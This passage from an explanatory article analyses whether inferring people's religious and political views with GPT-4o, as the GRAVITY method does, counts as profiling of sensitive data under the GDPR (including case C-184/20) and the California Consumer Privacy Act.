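The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as preferences and interests. Both the guess about sentences and the guess about religion are therefore profiling. Profiling requires a legal basis under Article 6, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests don't override. Article 9 also prohibits processing data that reveal religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions and certain other sensitive matters, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies.

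In case C-184/20, *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija*, the EU's Court of Justice considered data that reveal sensitive information only indirectly. A Lithuanian law required the online publication of declarations of private interests by people in public service and heads of publicly funded bodies. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains in *CJEU issue decision on special category data* that these declarations included details of a person's spouse or partner, from which readers could infer sexual orientation.

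In August 2022, the court ruled that publishing such details counts as processing sensitive data. According to another law firm, Wiggin, the court rejected a narrower interpretation because it would have treated some types of sensitive data differently from others and been inconsistent with the GDPR as a whole. Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* concludes that processing data that could indirectly reveal someone's religious beliefs or political views requires a basis under both Article 6 and Article 9.

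The Lithuanian website only published facts from which readers could draw conclusions, whereas GPT-4o draws the conclusions and stores them. A European bookseller using GRAVITY's method would therefore probably need explicit consent for the statements on religion and politics. Arguing that the guesses are unreliable would be a weak defence, because the court stated in a 2023 judgment about Meta that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct.

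Article 9 has an exception for data that people have manifestly made public, but Helena published a remark about a bakery, not her views on religion. The article also has an exception for scientific research, so the law may treat an academic study differently from a shop.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a further exception for AI development. It would cover sensitive data that remain in a system despite the developer's efforts to keep them out, when removing them would take disproportionate effort. The exception would be little help to GRAVITY's method, which deliberately creates records of people's beliefs.

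California's Consumer Privacy Act, which applies mainly to larger businesses, defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends or attitudes. In 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that people who request their data are generally entitled to see these inferences, even if the business generated them itself. People can also request corrections, though it is hard to prove that a guess about one's attitudes is inaccurate.

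The Californian act generally doesn't require a business to get an adult's consent before creating a profile of them, but it lets people limit how the business uses their sensitive information. This includes religious beliefs but, unlike in the EU, not political opinions. If Helena lived in California, she could find out that a bookseller had recorded her as devout and tell it to stop using that information to tailor descriptions. For an inferred political view, she would have to rely on the act's more general rights.
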